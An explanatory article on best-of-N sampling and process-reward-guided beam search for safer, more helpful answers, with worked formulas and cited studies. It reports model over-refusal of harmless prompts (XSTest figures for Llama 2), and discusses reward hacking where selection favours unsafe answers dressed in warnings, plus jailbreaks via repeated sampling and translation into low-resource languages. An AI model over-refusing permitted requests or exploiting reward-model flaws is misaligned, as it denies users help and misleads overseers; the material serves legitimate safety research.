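# Best-of-N Sampling and Beam Search for Safer and More Helpful Answers, and Whether the Gains from Mathematics and Coding Transfer

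## What does it mean to spend more compute on a safer or more helpful answer?

Best-of-N sampling and beam search are two ways of getting a better answer from a language model without retraining it. In both, the model writes more text than the user sees, and a second model's scores determine which text the user gets. This extra work is part of test-time compute, the computation a system uses while answering a prompt rather than during training. Researchers use the term test-time scaling when answers improve as that computation grows. The best-known successes came in mathematics and programming, where an answer key or a test program identifies wrong answers. It is less clear whether the same kind of search produces better refusals, letters and advice.

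### Why one prompt has many answers

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token from the prompt and everything written so far (Kumar, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025, *LLM Post-Training*). The software around the model then picks one. Under greedy decoding, it always takes the most probable token, which gives essentially the same answer on every run. Under sampling, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often unlikely tokens come up. One different token near the start can change the rest of the answer, so ten runs give ten answers of uneven quality.

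For safety the spread can be wide. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a small open model, and none of its single answers counted as harmful. They then drew 100 answers to each request, with the wording unchanged and the temperature at an ordinary 0.8. An automated evaluator now found a harmful answer for half of the requests. (Nobody had checked that particular evaluator against human judgement, so the exact share is soft.) The arithmetic behind such results is simple. If each attempt has an independent chance p of producing a harmful answer, K attempts produce at least one with probability

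1 − (1 − p)^K

and a chance of 1% per attempt grows to about 60% over 90 attempts. An attacker who can keep asking profits from this. A developer can in principle profit too, since a model that usually falls for a disguised request may still refuse it now and then, and enough attempts will contain a refusal. But something has to pick the refusal out.

### The model that gives the scores

A reward model gives each candidate answer a score meant to track its quality or safety. The language model that writes the candidates is called the policy model, a term from reinforcement learning.

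People find it hard to put a number on a letter of apology and much easier to say which of two letters they prefer. Reward models therefore usually learn from preference pairs. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example in which a user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma"; another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political offices change hands. The user preferred the second answer. To turn many such choices into scores, developers commonly assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores r:

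P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The reward model is often a pretrained language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. The preferences can come from another language model instead of people, which is cheaper but passes on that model's biases.

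The formula uses only the differences between scores, so the scores have no natural zero. A score of 3 means that the reward model ranks the answer above one that scores 2 on the same prompt, not that the answer is safe. If all the candidates are harmful, one of them still has the highest score.

Reward models also differ in when they can score an answer. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, separates outcome reward models (ORMs), which score only finished answers, from process reward models (PRMs), which can score an unfinished answer after each step. In mathematics, a step is roughly a line of working. *STAIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers one way to define a step in a conversation about a dangerous request. It trains a model to write titled blocks of reasoning about the request and its risks before the final answer, and each block counts as a step. Its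 PRM learned from pairs of partial answers with the same number of steps, again using the Bradley–Terry formula, along with some pairs of complete answers.

### Choosing among answers, or thinking longer

In best-of-N sampling, the policy model independently generates N complete answers. The reward model scores them all, and the system returns the answer with the highest score.

Beam search here extends several partial answers one step at a time. After each step, the PRM scores them, and the search keeps only the few with the highest scores. The older method of the same name searches for the most probable text instead.

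Reranking answers with a learned reward model is at least as old in open-ended writing, where no answer key exists, as it is in mathematics. Liu and colleagues trace best-of-N to 2020 work by Stiennon and others on summarising text, and to WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI system that answered open questions with the help of a web browser. Both scored answers with a model of human preferences. Wu's survey instead cites Cobbe and others, who in 2021 trained verifiers to pick out correct solutions to school mathematics problems. Searching over single steps and applying these methods to refusals are newer.

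The policy model can instead use the same computation to write a much longer chain of reasoning before a single answer, working through the problem and sometimes catching its own mistakes. Wu also counts this as test-time scaling and gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which learned to produce long chains of reasoning through reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards. This approach needs no reward model at the time of answering, because all the extra reasoning goes into one answer. Kumar and colleagues list diminishing returns, longer waits and the environmental burden among the drawbacks of test-time scaling, and these apply to both approaches.

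Many systems combine search with other methods, which makes their results harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues first trained their model to reason about risk, then added best-of-N and beam search. Comparing the finished system with the original model therefore measures the combined effect of the training, the longer reasoning and the search. To isolate the effect of the search, one has to compare the trained model with and without it.

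### How researchers score safety

The simplest safety measure is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that get a harmful answer. Many of these prompts are jailbreaks, which disguise a forbidden request so that a model will comply. Evaluators can disagree about what counts as success. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight published evaluators to identical sets of answers. On the 520 answers that Llama 3 gave under one attack, a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark counted 1.9% as successes, OpenAI's moderation filter counted 7.7%, and the human annotator, who was one of the paper's authors, counted 5.0%. The filter reads the answer without the request, and nearly all the answers that it flagged but the annotator did not count as successes were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons.

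Nguyen and colleagues found a far larger gap for an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The attack succeeded 96.0% of the time when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but only 2.7% when the score also depended on how specific and convincing the answer was. In many of the supposed successes, the model only translated the request back into English.

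Attack success rates depend on the number of attempts as well as the evaluator. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that two attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and each measures its own quantity validly. A rate that allows an attacker many tries per request does not estimate the same quantity as a rate that allows one. This is easy to overlook with best-of-N because the developer and the attacker may each use eight samples, but the developer's eight hidden drafts lower the rate while the attacker's eight tries raise it.

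Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a scale. Their benchmark, usually written StrongReject, has 313 forbidden prompts in six categories, among them violence, disinformation and illegal goods. An evaluator model judges whether the answer refuses, and rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. After conversion of both ratings to a range from 0 to 1, the score is

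(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An answer that complies and gets a 4 for specificity and a 3 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.625. The goodness score that Zhang and colleagues report is one minus this figure, here 0.375, so that higher is safer. The evaluator holds up well against people. On 1,361 answers with human ratings, its scores were off by 0.077 on average, while a simple search for refusal phrases was off by 0.580.

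The formula gives refusals and gibberish a perfect goodness score, because neither helps an attacker. All the prompts are forbidden ones, so a model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would also score 1.0.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request. It contains 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about where to buy a can of coke, and 200 harmful prompts for contrast. Llama 2 with its original system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. The test mainly measures refusal, so a direct attempt to answer counts as compliance even if the answer is wrong. Röttger and colleagues also warn that the harmful prompts are not a comprehensive safety test.

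The meaning of an XSTest figure also depends on which set of prompts it comes from. Zhang and colleagues used only the harmful prompts, which don't measure over-refusal, and they counted partial refusals together with full ones. Röttger and colleagues count an answer as a partial refusal even if it declines only in its first sentence and then complies.

### How researchers score helpfulness

For open-ended help, the usual measure is a win rate, the share of pairwise comparisons in which a judge, normally another language model, prefers a model's answer to a reference answer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes one such benchmark, AlpacaEval, and corrects a flaw in it. The model under test and a GPT-4 Turbo baseline both answer 805 instructions. A judge, also built on GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better,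 and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. A model compared with itself gets 50%.

The judge strongly favors longer answers. When Dubois and colleagues asked the baseline model to be concise, its win rate fell to 22.9%, and when they asked for as much detail as possible, it rose to 64.3%. They correct for this with a regression that has separate terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero estimates the win rate at equal length. With this correction, the baseline's win rate under the same two requests ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that the correction works properly only with both long and short answers from each model, and that AlpacaEval does not check for this.

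Arena-Hard is a similar benchmark with more demanding prompts, drawn from crowdsourced data. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reports that Arena-Hard reaches 98.6% agreement with the rankings of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two anonymous models, at a cost of $20 per evaluation. AlpacaEval's corrected win rate has a rank correlation of 0.98 with the same site. Both figures measure how well a benchmark ranks different models. A best-of-N study compares answers from a single model, which tend to resemble each other more, so a judge that ranks different models correctly may be less reliable at comparing these answers.

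IFEval needs no judge because its prompts contain instructions that a short program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a required keyword. The results are easy to trust but narrow in scope, since a complaint to a landlord can have the required 300 words and still be a bad letter.

### What changes without an answer key

In mathematics, a right answer exists and can be recognised. Developers can therefore train a reward model on solutions they know to be right or wrong, then check the answer it selects against an answer key, independently of the reward model. Liu and colleagues point out that such automatic checks capture only a narrow notion of quality and do not directly measure helpfulness, safety, tone or style.

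There is no answer key for a refusal or a letter. The reward model that selects the answer learned from preferences, and in most experiments so did the judge that grades it. If both overrate long answers or certain polite openings, a search that finds more of them will seem to improve the answers. A higher score after search could mean that the user gets a better answer or that the two models share a bias, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

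Zhang and colleagues nonetheless concluded that the benefits of test-time scaling extend from mathematics and coding to safety and helpfulness. Testing that claim requires checking whether search is still worth the extra compute when the reward model can only estimate how good an answer is, and whether this holds for both harmful and harmless requests.

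## How does best-of-N selection work, and when does a larger N stop helping?

Best-of-N samples N independent answers and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. At N = 1, it is ordinary sampling. A company can use it even on a model that it rents and cannot retrain. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling every score would not change which answer is selected. The only number to choose is N. A larger N takes more computation, and whether it also gives better answers depends on the kind of mistakes the reward model makes.

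### Three formulas

If a single answer has probability p of being good, the chance that N samples include at least one good answer is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same formula that gives a persistent attacker's chance of success. If one answer in ten is good, 8 samples include a good one 57% of the time, and 32 samples include one 97% of the time.

The probability p applies to a single prompt, so an average over many prompts can mislead. A model that gives safe answers 60% of the time overall might do so at that rate on every prompt, and then eight samples will nearly always include a safe answer. But it might also be safe every time on 60% of prompts and never on the other 40%, and then drawing more samples doesn't help.

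A good candidate is useful only if the system returns it. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, compare the selected answer with one fresh sample from the same policy model and let the reward model decide which is better. The comparison involves N + 1 independent samples: the N candidates and the fresh one. If no two answers tie, each sample is equally likely to have the top score, so the fresh one has it with probability 1/(N + 1). The selected answer therefore wins with probability

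N / (N + 1)

Ties lower this figure. In the simplest example from Beirami and colleagues, a model has only two possible answers, each with probability one half, and the reward model scores one higher. With a large N, the system returns the higher-scoring answer almost every time. But the fresh sample is the same answer half the time, and a tie counts as half a win, so the win rate levels off at 75%.

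The remaining formula measures how far selection moves the system away from the policy model's usual answers. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It takes the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become and averages this over the answers that the system now returns. For best-of-N it is at most

log N − (N − 1)/N

with natural logarithms. Many earlier papers treated this expression as the exact divergence, and Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper limit. In the two-answer example the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without end. The formula is also loose for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", to which a model has few likely answers. It is close to exact when there are very many possible answers and each is improbable, as with most letters or essays.

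| N | Win rate against a fresh sample, at most | KL divergence, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 0 |
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 |
| 8 | 88.9% | 1.20 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 |
| 256 | 99.6% | 4.55 |

Increasing N from one to eight raises the win rate by up to 39 points, but another eightfold increase, to 64 samples, adds fewer than ten.

Researchers track the divergence because a small value suggests that the system keeps the policy model's abilities. Best-of-N also can't make any particular answer more than N times as likely as it was under the policy model, because the answer has only N chances to appear. If the policy model produces some disastrous answer once in a million attempts, best-of-8 returns it at most eight times in a million, however badly the reward model misjudges it. Beirami and colleagues also found in small worked examples that best-of-N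 comes close to the highest win rate possible for a given divergence. It came closer than sampling until a score passes a threshold, although that method raises the score more for the same compute.

The same reward model selects the answer and determines which answer wins, so the win rates in the table, N/(N + 1), measure quality only if the model ranks answers the way the user would. If a reward model gave every possible answer a random score, best-of-8 would still win 89% of comparisons by those scores, but a human reader would see no improvement.

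### The judge sets the ceiling

The effect of an imperfect reward model is easiest to calculate when the model only accepts or rejects each answer. Suppose that 60% of a policy model's answers to a prompt are safe, and that the reward model accepts 95% of the safe answers and 10% of the unsafe ones. The system draws N answers and returns a random one of those that the reward model accepts. If the reward model rejects all N, the system returns one of them at random.

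Among eight samples a safe answer is almost certain to exist: the chance is 1 − 0.4^8, or 99.9%. But the judge's verdict is all the system has to go on. Of all the answers the policy model writes, 57% are safe and accepted (0.60 × 0.95), and 4% are unsafe and accepted (0.40 × 0.10). A randomly chosen accepted answer is therefore safe with probability

0.57 / (0.57 + 0.04) = 0.57 / 0.61 ≈ 93%

In this calculation, 7% of accepted answers are unsafe regardless of N. A larger N makes it more likely that the judge accepts at least one answer, but that chance is already above 99.9% at N = 8. Beyond that, more samples only add accepted answers, without lowering the share that are unsafe.

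In general, if p is the share of safe answers, a the share of safe answers that the judge accepts and b the share of unsafe answers that it accepts, the ceiling is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Accepting unsafe answers lowers the ceiling much more than rejecting safe ones. If the judge accepted every safe answer instead of 95% of them, the ceiling would rise only from 93.4% to 93.8%, but if it accepted 1% of unsafe answers instead of 10%, the ceiling would rise to 99.3%. Wrongly rejecting a safe answer usually means only that another sample is needed, whereas wrongly accepting an unsafe one can put it in front of the user.

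The ceiling also depends on the policy model. Suppose a jailbreak lowers the share of safe answers from 60% to 5%, and the judge is as accurate as before. With enough samples, the candidates will still include a safe answer, but only 33% of accepted answers will be safe. Selection works worst on the prompts where the policy model most often gives unsafe answers, unless the judge is much better at recognising harm than the policy model is at avoiding it.

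In mathematics, an answer key or a proof checker can bring b close to zero, and the ceiling then approaches 100% for any prompt that the policy model can solve at all. Studies of mathematics and coding therefore often report the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds. For refusals or advice, that figure is only the success rate that a perfect judge could achieve.

### How more samples can make the answer worse

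With two verdicts, the result levels off. Most reward models give graded scores, and then it can also fall.

In a second version of the example, the judge has the same error rates but also ranks the answers it accepts. We assume that one answer in a hundred is unsafe yet scores above all the others, perhaps because it surrounds dangerous instructions with responsible-sounding warnings. These answers are part of the 4% that are unsafe and accepted. The judge ranks the other accepted answers in random order. The table gives the chance of a safe answer at each N.

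| N | A safe answer exists | System returns a safe answer, two verdicts | System returns a safe answer, flawed ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 84.0% | 80.4% | 79.8% |
| 4 | 97.4% | 91.5% | 89.2% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 93.4% | 87.6% |
| 16 | over 99.9% | 93.4% | 80.9% |
| 64 | over 99.9% | 93.4% | 49.9% |

The flawed answers are too rare to matter when the system draws two or four samples. With 64 samples, at least one flawed answer appears 47% of the time, and the system then always selects a flawed answer. The best choice in this example is N = 5, which gives a safe answer just under 90% of the time, while N = 64 does worse than no selection.

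This fall in true quality as the score rises is called over-optimisation or reward hacking, or safety hacking when the score comes from a safety filter. The statistical cause is the winner's curse. In an auction, bidders estimate what an item is worth, and the winning bid tends to be based on an overestimate. Similarly, an answer can score highest among N because it is good or because the reward model has overrated it, and a larger N gives more chances for a gross overestimate.

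To measure the effect, researchers need a measure of quality that was not used to select the answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, 2022) provides one by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human preference and training "proxy" reward models on its labels. An experimenter can then select answers with a proxy and grade them with the gold model at any N, without hiring annotators. The drawback is that the gold model only approximates human judgement.

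Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) formally define over-optimisation in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. It occurs when, beyond some value of N, the expected true reward is lower than at that value, even though the expected proxy score and the KL divergence keep rising. They call this value the hacking threshold.

Their analysis replaces each proxy score with its percentile u among the policy model's answers to the prompt, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The percentile of a single sample is equally likely to fall anywhere. The highest of N percentiles has the density N·u^(N−1), which piles up near 1 as N grows. If r(u) is the average true quality of answers at percentile u, the expected quality of the selected answer is

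∫ r(u) · N · u^(N−1) du, from 0 to 1

A larger N gives more weight to r(u) near u = 1. The selected answer comes from the top 5% of scores 34% of the time with N = 8, and 92% of the time with N = 50. A reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs of answers therefore becomes a worse guide to how well it selects as N grows, and this accuracy is what preference training and most tests of reward models measure.

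Khalaf and colleagues then present a theorem, headed "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", on how true quality changes as N grows. It allows four cases: quality may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Since quality can rise throughout, the theorem doesn't show that reward hacking is inevitable. It is also stated for any bounded, non-negative true reward, but doesn't hold for all of them. If r(u) = u − u^10 + u^100, for instance, expected quality peaks at N = 4, falls until N is about 26 and then climbs well above its earlier peak. For best-of-N, the theorem does hold when true quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. A developer who relies on the theorem to stop increasing N at the first decline is assuming that this condition is met.

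In their first experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to one prompt with a small language model, Pythia-1.4B. They deliberately made the proxy agree with the true reward except among the highest-scoring answers, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. As N increased, the true reward of the selected answer rose and then fell. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5% of answers, a more cautious selection rule achieved about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-N once N reached roughly 50.

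For a more realistic test, they trained proxies with 44 million parameters on between 10,000 and 80,000 preferences from a gold model. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. Some proxies showed the same rise and fall, while others disagreed with the gold model so much that it was best not to select at all. The experiments show that ordinary preference training can produce the pattern. But these models are tiny by 2026 standards, so the results can't show at what N it would begin for a large modern reward model.

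The cautious rule in these experiments is soft best-of-N. Instead of always returning the top answer, the system picks among the N at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0 every candidate has an equal chance, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-N. Khalaf and colleagues' tuning method, HedgeTune, finds the λ or the N at which true quality stops rising. For best-of-N it solves

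∫ r(u) · (1 + N ln u) · u^(N−1) du = 0

which sets the derivative of the expected quality to zero. To do this it needs a sample of answers with both proxy scores and true rewards. Where no true reward exists, the authors suggest a one-time calibration against a stronger and more expensive judge. That is reasonable if the expensive judge really is better. If it has the same weakness for long or polite answers, the tuning will approve the very answers it should guard against.

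### Is there a better way to use the same samples?

Because of over-optimisation, a different rule for choosing among the same N scored answers might do better than taking the one with the highest score. Audrey Huang, Adam Block and colleagues found in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) that plain best-of-N can be suboptimal. Block and Ved Sriraman later judged best-of-N against a different goal and reached a more favourable conclusion in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026).

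The earlier analysis, as Sriraman and Block describe it, assumes that the reward model's scores are close to the true rewards on typical answers, as measured by mean squared error. The aim is a high average true reward compared with that of a better model whose answers are not too different from the policy model's. Best-of-N falls short of the best possible guarantee in this setting because it favours high-scoring answers even when the policy model rarely produces them and the reward model's accuracy on them is unknown. Huang and colleagues proposed a more complicated rule that penalises answers the policy model is unlikely to produce, and this rule achieves the best guarantee. In practice, however, well-tuned best-of-N mostly did better than their rule, either in quality or in the number of samples required.

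Sriraman and Block explain the mismatch by changing what the theory measures. They define a reward model's error ε as the share of pairs of typical answers on which it disagrees with the truth about which is better, with ties counting half. This suits best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores. They also replace average reward with win rate. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, best-of-N's win rate then falls short of the better model's by at most

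N·ε + (the part of the better model's output that N samples are likely to miss)

The first term rises with N because best-of-N can make any answer at most N times as likely, so disagreements that affect a share ε of typical comparisons can affect at most N times that share after selection. The second term falls with N because more samples reach rarer answers. The best N balances the two. Sriraman and Block also prove that no rule that uses only samples and scores can guarantee a much smaller shortfall in the worst case, so tuned best-of-N is optimal in this sense.

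The guarantee is pessimistic because it covers the worst possible arrangement of errors. If a reward model misjudges 5% of typical pairs, N·ε reaches 1 at N = 20. A win rate cannot fall by more than 1, so beyond that point the bound rules nothing out. Many reward models will still be useful at N = 20, but how useful depends on where their errors lie, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show.

Whether best-of-N looks optimal can depend on whether it is judged by average reward or by win rate, because only average reward reflects the size of each mistake. Suppose selection improves 99 answers out of 100 by one point each and worsens the other by 1,000. It wins 99% of its comparisons with ordinary sampling, yet the average reward falls by about nine points. The older proofs against best-of-N rely on cases like this, in which a reward model misjudges a few rare answers with extreme true rewards.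 They no longer work when performance is measured by win rate, because each of those answers then counts as only one lost comparison.

Which objective is better depends on the use. If a reader is choosing between drafts of a letter, a win rate captures most of what matters. If an answer might contain working instructions for a weapon, the average is the better guide, because one disaster can outweigh many small improvements. When every answer is either safe or unsafe, the two objectives agree, and tuned best-of-N is optimal under both. The argument for a more cautious rule applies when some unsafe answers are much worse than others.

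The favourable result also weakens when the opponent is a different model, as in AlpacaEval. Sriraman and Block extend their theorem to such benchmarks if no baseline answer is more than L times as likely under the baseline as under the policy model, but the reward-error term then grows by a factor of L. For long answers from another model, L could be enormous. Sriraman and Block criticise the earlier work for assuming the same kind of limit for its target model, because modern models write such long answers. They say that they chose their own condition for convenience and that a weaker one could replace it.

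Sriraman and Block propose a simple rule that removes the danger of choosing too large an N, which remains even when N is tuned. The system draws N answers, keeps the top N/M by score and returns one of those at random. With N = 64 and M = 8, it picks at random from the eight highest-scoring answers. If M stays at 8, increasing N makes the estimate of the top eighth more precise without pushing the choice towards more extreme scores, so the guarantee no longer gets worse as N grows. However, M now needs tuning instead, and the rule uses more samples than plain best-of-8 for a similar degree of selection. Sriraman and Block expect plain best-of-N to remain the usual choice where developers can control N.

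### Choosing N from logged answers

A developer still has to find the right N for a particular policy model and reward model. The developer cannot choose it from the proxy score, because the selected answer's score rises with N whether or not its quality does. Testing each candidate N on live users would be slow, and HedgeTune needs a true reward for every answer in its sample.

Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* how to estimate the effect of any N from ordinary logs. Their method needs only one answer per prompt and a record of its outcome, such as whether it solved the task or the user liked it.

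The logs come from single samples, so they contain too many low-scoring answers to represent what best-of-N would return, and the method corrects for this by weighting them. If a share F of the policy model's answers to a prompt score below the logged answer, and ties are negligible, best-of-N is N·F^(N−1) times as likely to return that answer as ordinary sampling is. For N = 8, an answer at the 90th percentile gets a weight of 3.8, and one at the median gets a weight of 0.06. To estimate F, the developer draws more answers to the same prompt and counts how many score lower, without needing to observe their outcomes. A weighted average of the logged outcomes then estimates how well best-of-N would have done. A separate model that predicts outcomes reduces the noise, and the estimate remains valid in large samples even if the predictions are poor.

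A developer can use these estimates to pick N in two ways. The first is to choose the N with the highest estimated quality. The second, which Schweisthal and colleagues call Safe Improvement, is to calculate a cautious lower bound on each N's gain over a single sample, then choose the N with the highest bound, or N = 1 if no bound is above zero.

They tested both on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems with known answers, which show whether a response is correct. Three small policy models wrote 512 answers to each question, and two reward models scored them. The reward model from the Skywork series suited the task well, while the one from the OpenAssistant project (OASST) suited it poorly. The table shows the change in accuracy against a single sample, in percentage points, on 1,319 questions that were not used to choose N. The last two columns are averages over 100 simulated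 logs.

| Reward model | Policy model | Always N = 256 | Highest estimate | Safe Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | Gemma 2 2B | +23.7 | +22.9 | +20.6 |
| Skywork | Llama 3.2 3B | +15.9 | +15.1 | +14.1 |
| Skywork | Qwen3.5 4B | +3.1 | +2.9 | +2.2 |
| OASST | Gemma 2 2B | +4.2 | +4.5 | +4.0 |
| OASST | Llama 3.2 3B | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.05 |
| OASST | Qwen3.5 4B | −1.50 | −0.82 | −0.19 |

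For each policy model, both reward models chose from the same candidate answers. Gemma's 256 attempts at each question contained enough correct answers for a gain of nearly 24 points, but the OASST model recovered only about four. For Qwen, the OASST model turned a three-point gain into a loss, and the best N was 1. These results come from mathematics, where the policy models often find the correct answer, but an answer key used only for final grading can't stop a poor reward model from selecting a wrong one.

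The table also shows that Safe Improvement's caution lost it one to three points with Skywork, where a large N was the right choice. With OASST and Qwen, where any selection did harm, choosing the highest estimate lowered accuracy in 73% of the simulated logs, and Safe Improvement did so in 14%. Its guarantee limits this rate to about 5%, but only as the log becomes very large.

Large values of N are hard to assess because few logged answers resemble what best-of-N would return. At N = 256, nearly all of the weight falls on the highest-scoring answers, and the 3,973 logged questions carried about as much information as 25 equally weighted ones. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true accuracy only 75% to 90% of the time. When Schweisthal and colleagues also allowed N = 512, the share of logs in which Safe Improvement did harm rose from 14% to 33% for Qwen with OASST.

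A developer could use the same method for refusals by replacing the answer key with a careful human verdict on one logged answer per prompt. The guarantee would then cover only the average over all prompts, so a larger N could pass the test by improving answers to many harmless questions while worsening answers to a few dangerous ones, unless the developer tested the dangerous prompts separately.

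## How does beam search guided by a process reward model work?

In best-of-N, the policy model finishes all N answers before the reward model scores any of them, so an answer that goes wrong in its first lines uses as much computation as a good one. Beam search drops weak answers while they are still short, which leaves more computation for the promising ones.

### One round of the search

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, set out the usual procedure. The search keeps K partial answers at a time, where K is the beam width. Each round goes as follows:

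1. The policy model writes M possible next steps, or successors, for each of the K partial answers. This gives K × M longer partial answers.
2. The PRM scores each of these, taking into account the prompt and everything written so far.
3. The search keeps the K partial answers with the highest scores and drops the rest.

The rounds continue until the answers are complete, and the system returns the one with the highest score. If a single step covered a whole answer, there would be only one round, and the method would be best-of-N.

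When the scores are accurate, beam search can do far better than best-of-N while generating the same number of steps. Suppose a good answer needs three good steps in a row, each step has a 50% chance of being good, and the scores are always right. One answer in eight is then good, so best-of-8 finds a good one 66% of the time. Beam search with a width of 2 and 4 successors, starting from eight opening steps, also generates eight steps per round. It succeeds 98% of the time because it builds on a bad step only when it has too few good ones. With ten steps per answer, best-of-8 succeeds less than 1% of the time, while beam search still succeeds 94% of the time.

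Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* for a method that samples an answer one step at a time. With exact scores, its advantage over sampling whole answers can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. But the method must be given accurate scores for unfinished answers.

### An example with a borderline request

A user writes that his father has died and asks how to get past the password on the father's laptop. A grieving son should get help, but a thief could send the same message. The scores in this example are invented.

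The policy model first writes eight opening steps. The search keeps the two with the highest PRM scores and drops the other six, including one that begins with password-cracking software. Opening A, which scores 1.4, assumes that the user probably wants family photos and has a right to them, but adds that instructions would also work on a stolen laptop. Opening B, which scores 1.1, treats the request as possible unauthorised access.

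In the second round, the policy model writes four successors for each opening.

| Opening | Next step | Score | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Plan to suggest the manufacturer or a repair shop that checks ownership | 2.1 | Yes |
| A | Plan to explain how to copy the photos using another computer | 1.7 | Yes |
| A | Repeat the analysis in different words | 0.9 | No |
| A | Compare password-cracking programs | −0.4 | No |
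| B | Plan to refuse, but mention the manufacturer's support line | 1.5 | No |
| B | Plan to refuse because nobody can verify the story | 1.2 | No |
| B | Plan to ask for proof of ownership | 0.8 | No |
| B | Plan to warn about computer-crime laws | 0.3 | No |

In the third round, the policy model writes four final answers from each of the two remaining plans. The user receives the highest-scoring answer, which offers condolences and lists the documents a manufacturer is likely to want.

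Here, beam search produced eight different final answers from opening A, while best-of-8 completes each opening only once. But it discarded everything from opening B, including a plan that scored 1.5. If the PRM's score for that plan was wrong, the search could not detect the error.

### What counts as a step

A proof divides naturally into lines of working, but a letter or a refusal has no such obvious steps, so the designer of the search has to choose where to divide it.

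STAIR treats each titled block of reasoning as a step, and the final answer as another. The blocks are long, so the search has few points at which to choose. In the three examples Zhang and colleagues print of their trained model resisting a jailbreak, the model writes only one or two blocks of reasoning before it refuses. On answers like these, beam search makes two or three selections, so it isn't very different from best-of-N.

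Steps can also be much smaller. *TreeBoN* (Qiu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) cuts answers into segments with a fixed number of tokens. It also describes earlier methods that select after every token or after each semantically complete segment, roughly a phrase or sentence.

Short steps let the search change course sooner, but they give the reward model less text to score. The words "To get into the laptop, you should" don't show whether the answer will be dangerous. Ordinary reward models are especially poor at scoring such fragments because they are trained on complete answers. When Qiu and colleagues used one to score the first third of longer answers, the scores correlated little with those of the complete answers, even when the cut came at the end of a semantically complete segment. Stepwise search therefore needs a reward model that can score unfinished text.

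### How STAIR builds a PRM for safety and helpfulness

In mathematics, a developer can judge a partial solution by finishing it many times and counting how often the result matches the answer key. STAIR uses the same idea but replaces the answer key with the policy model's own ratings.

The policy model first has to learn to write in steps. Zhang and colleagues took 10,000 prompts from a safety dataset and 10,000 from a general helpfulness dataset. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite the answers as titled reasoning steps with a final answer, and told it to turn to a safety analysis whenever it found a risk. After removing badly formatted and unsafe answers, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the rest.

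The fine-tuned model then explored many ways of answering each training prompt through Monte Carlo tree search. The prompt is the root of the tree, and each branch adds one reasoning step. The search repeatedly picks a promising partial answer, adds four possible next steps, continues one of them to a final answer and scores that answer. To choose where to go next, it compares steps by

value + 1.5 × √(ln(visits to the parent) / visits to this step)

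The second term is a bonus for steps that the search has seldom tried. The budget was 200 of these iterations per prompt.

The model rated its own final answers. For safety it chose only between safe and unsafe, and for helpfulness it gave a rating from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues rescaled both to the range from −1 to 1 and combined the safety rating S and the helpfulness rating H into one reward:

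R = S × H + 2S

| Final answer | S | H | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and very helpful | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Safe but unhelpful, such as a curt refusal | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Unsafe but vague | −1 | −1 | −1 |
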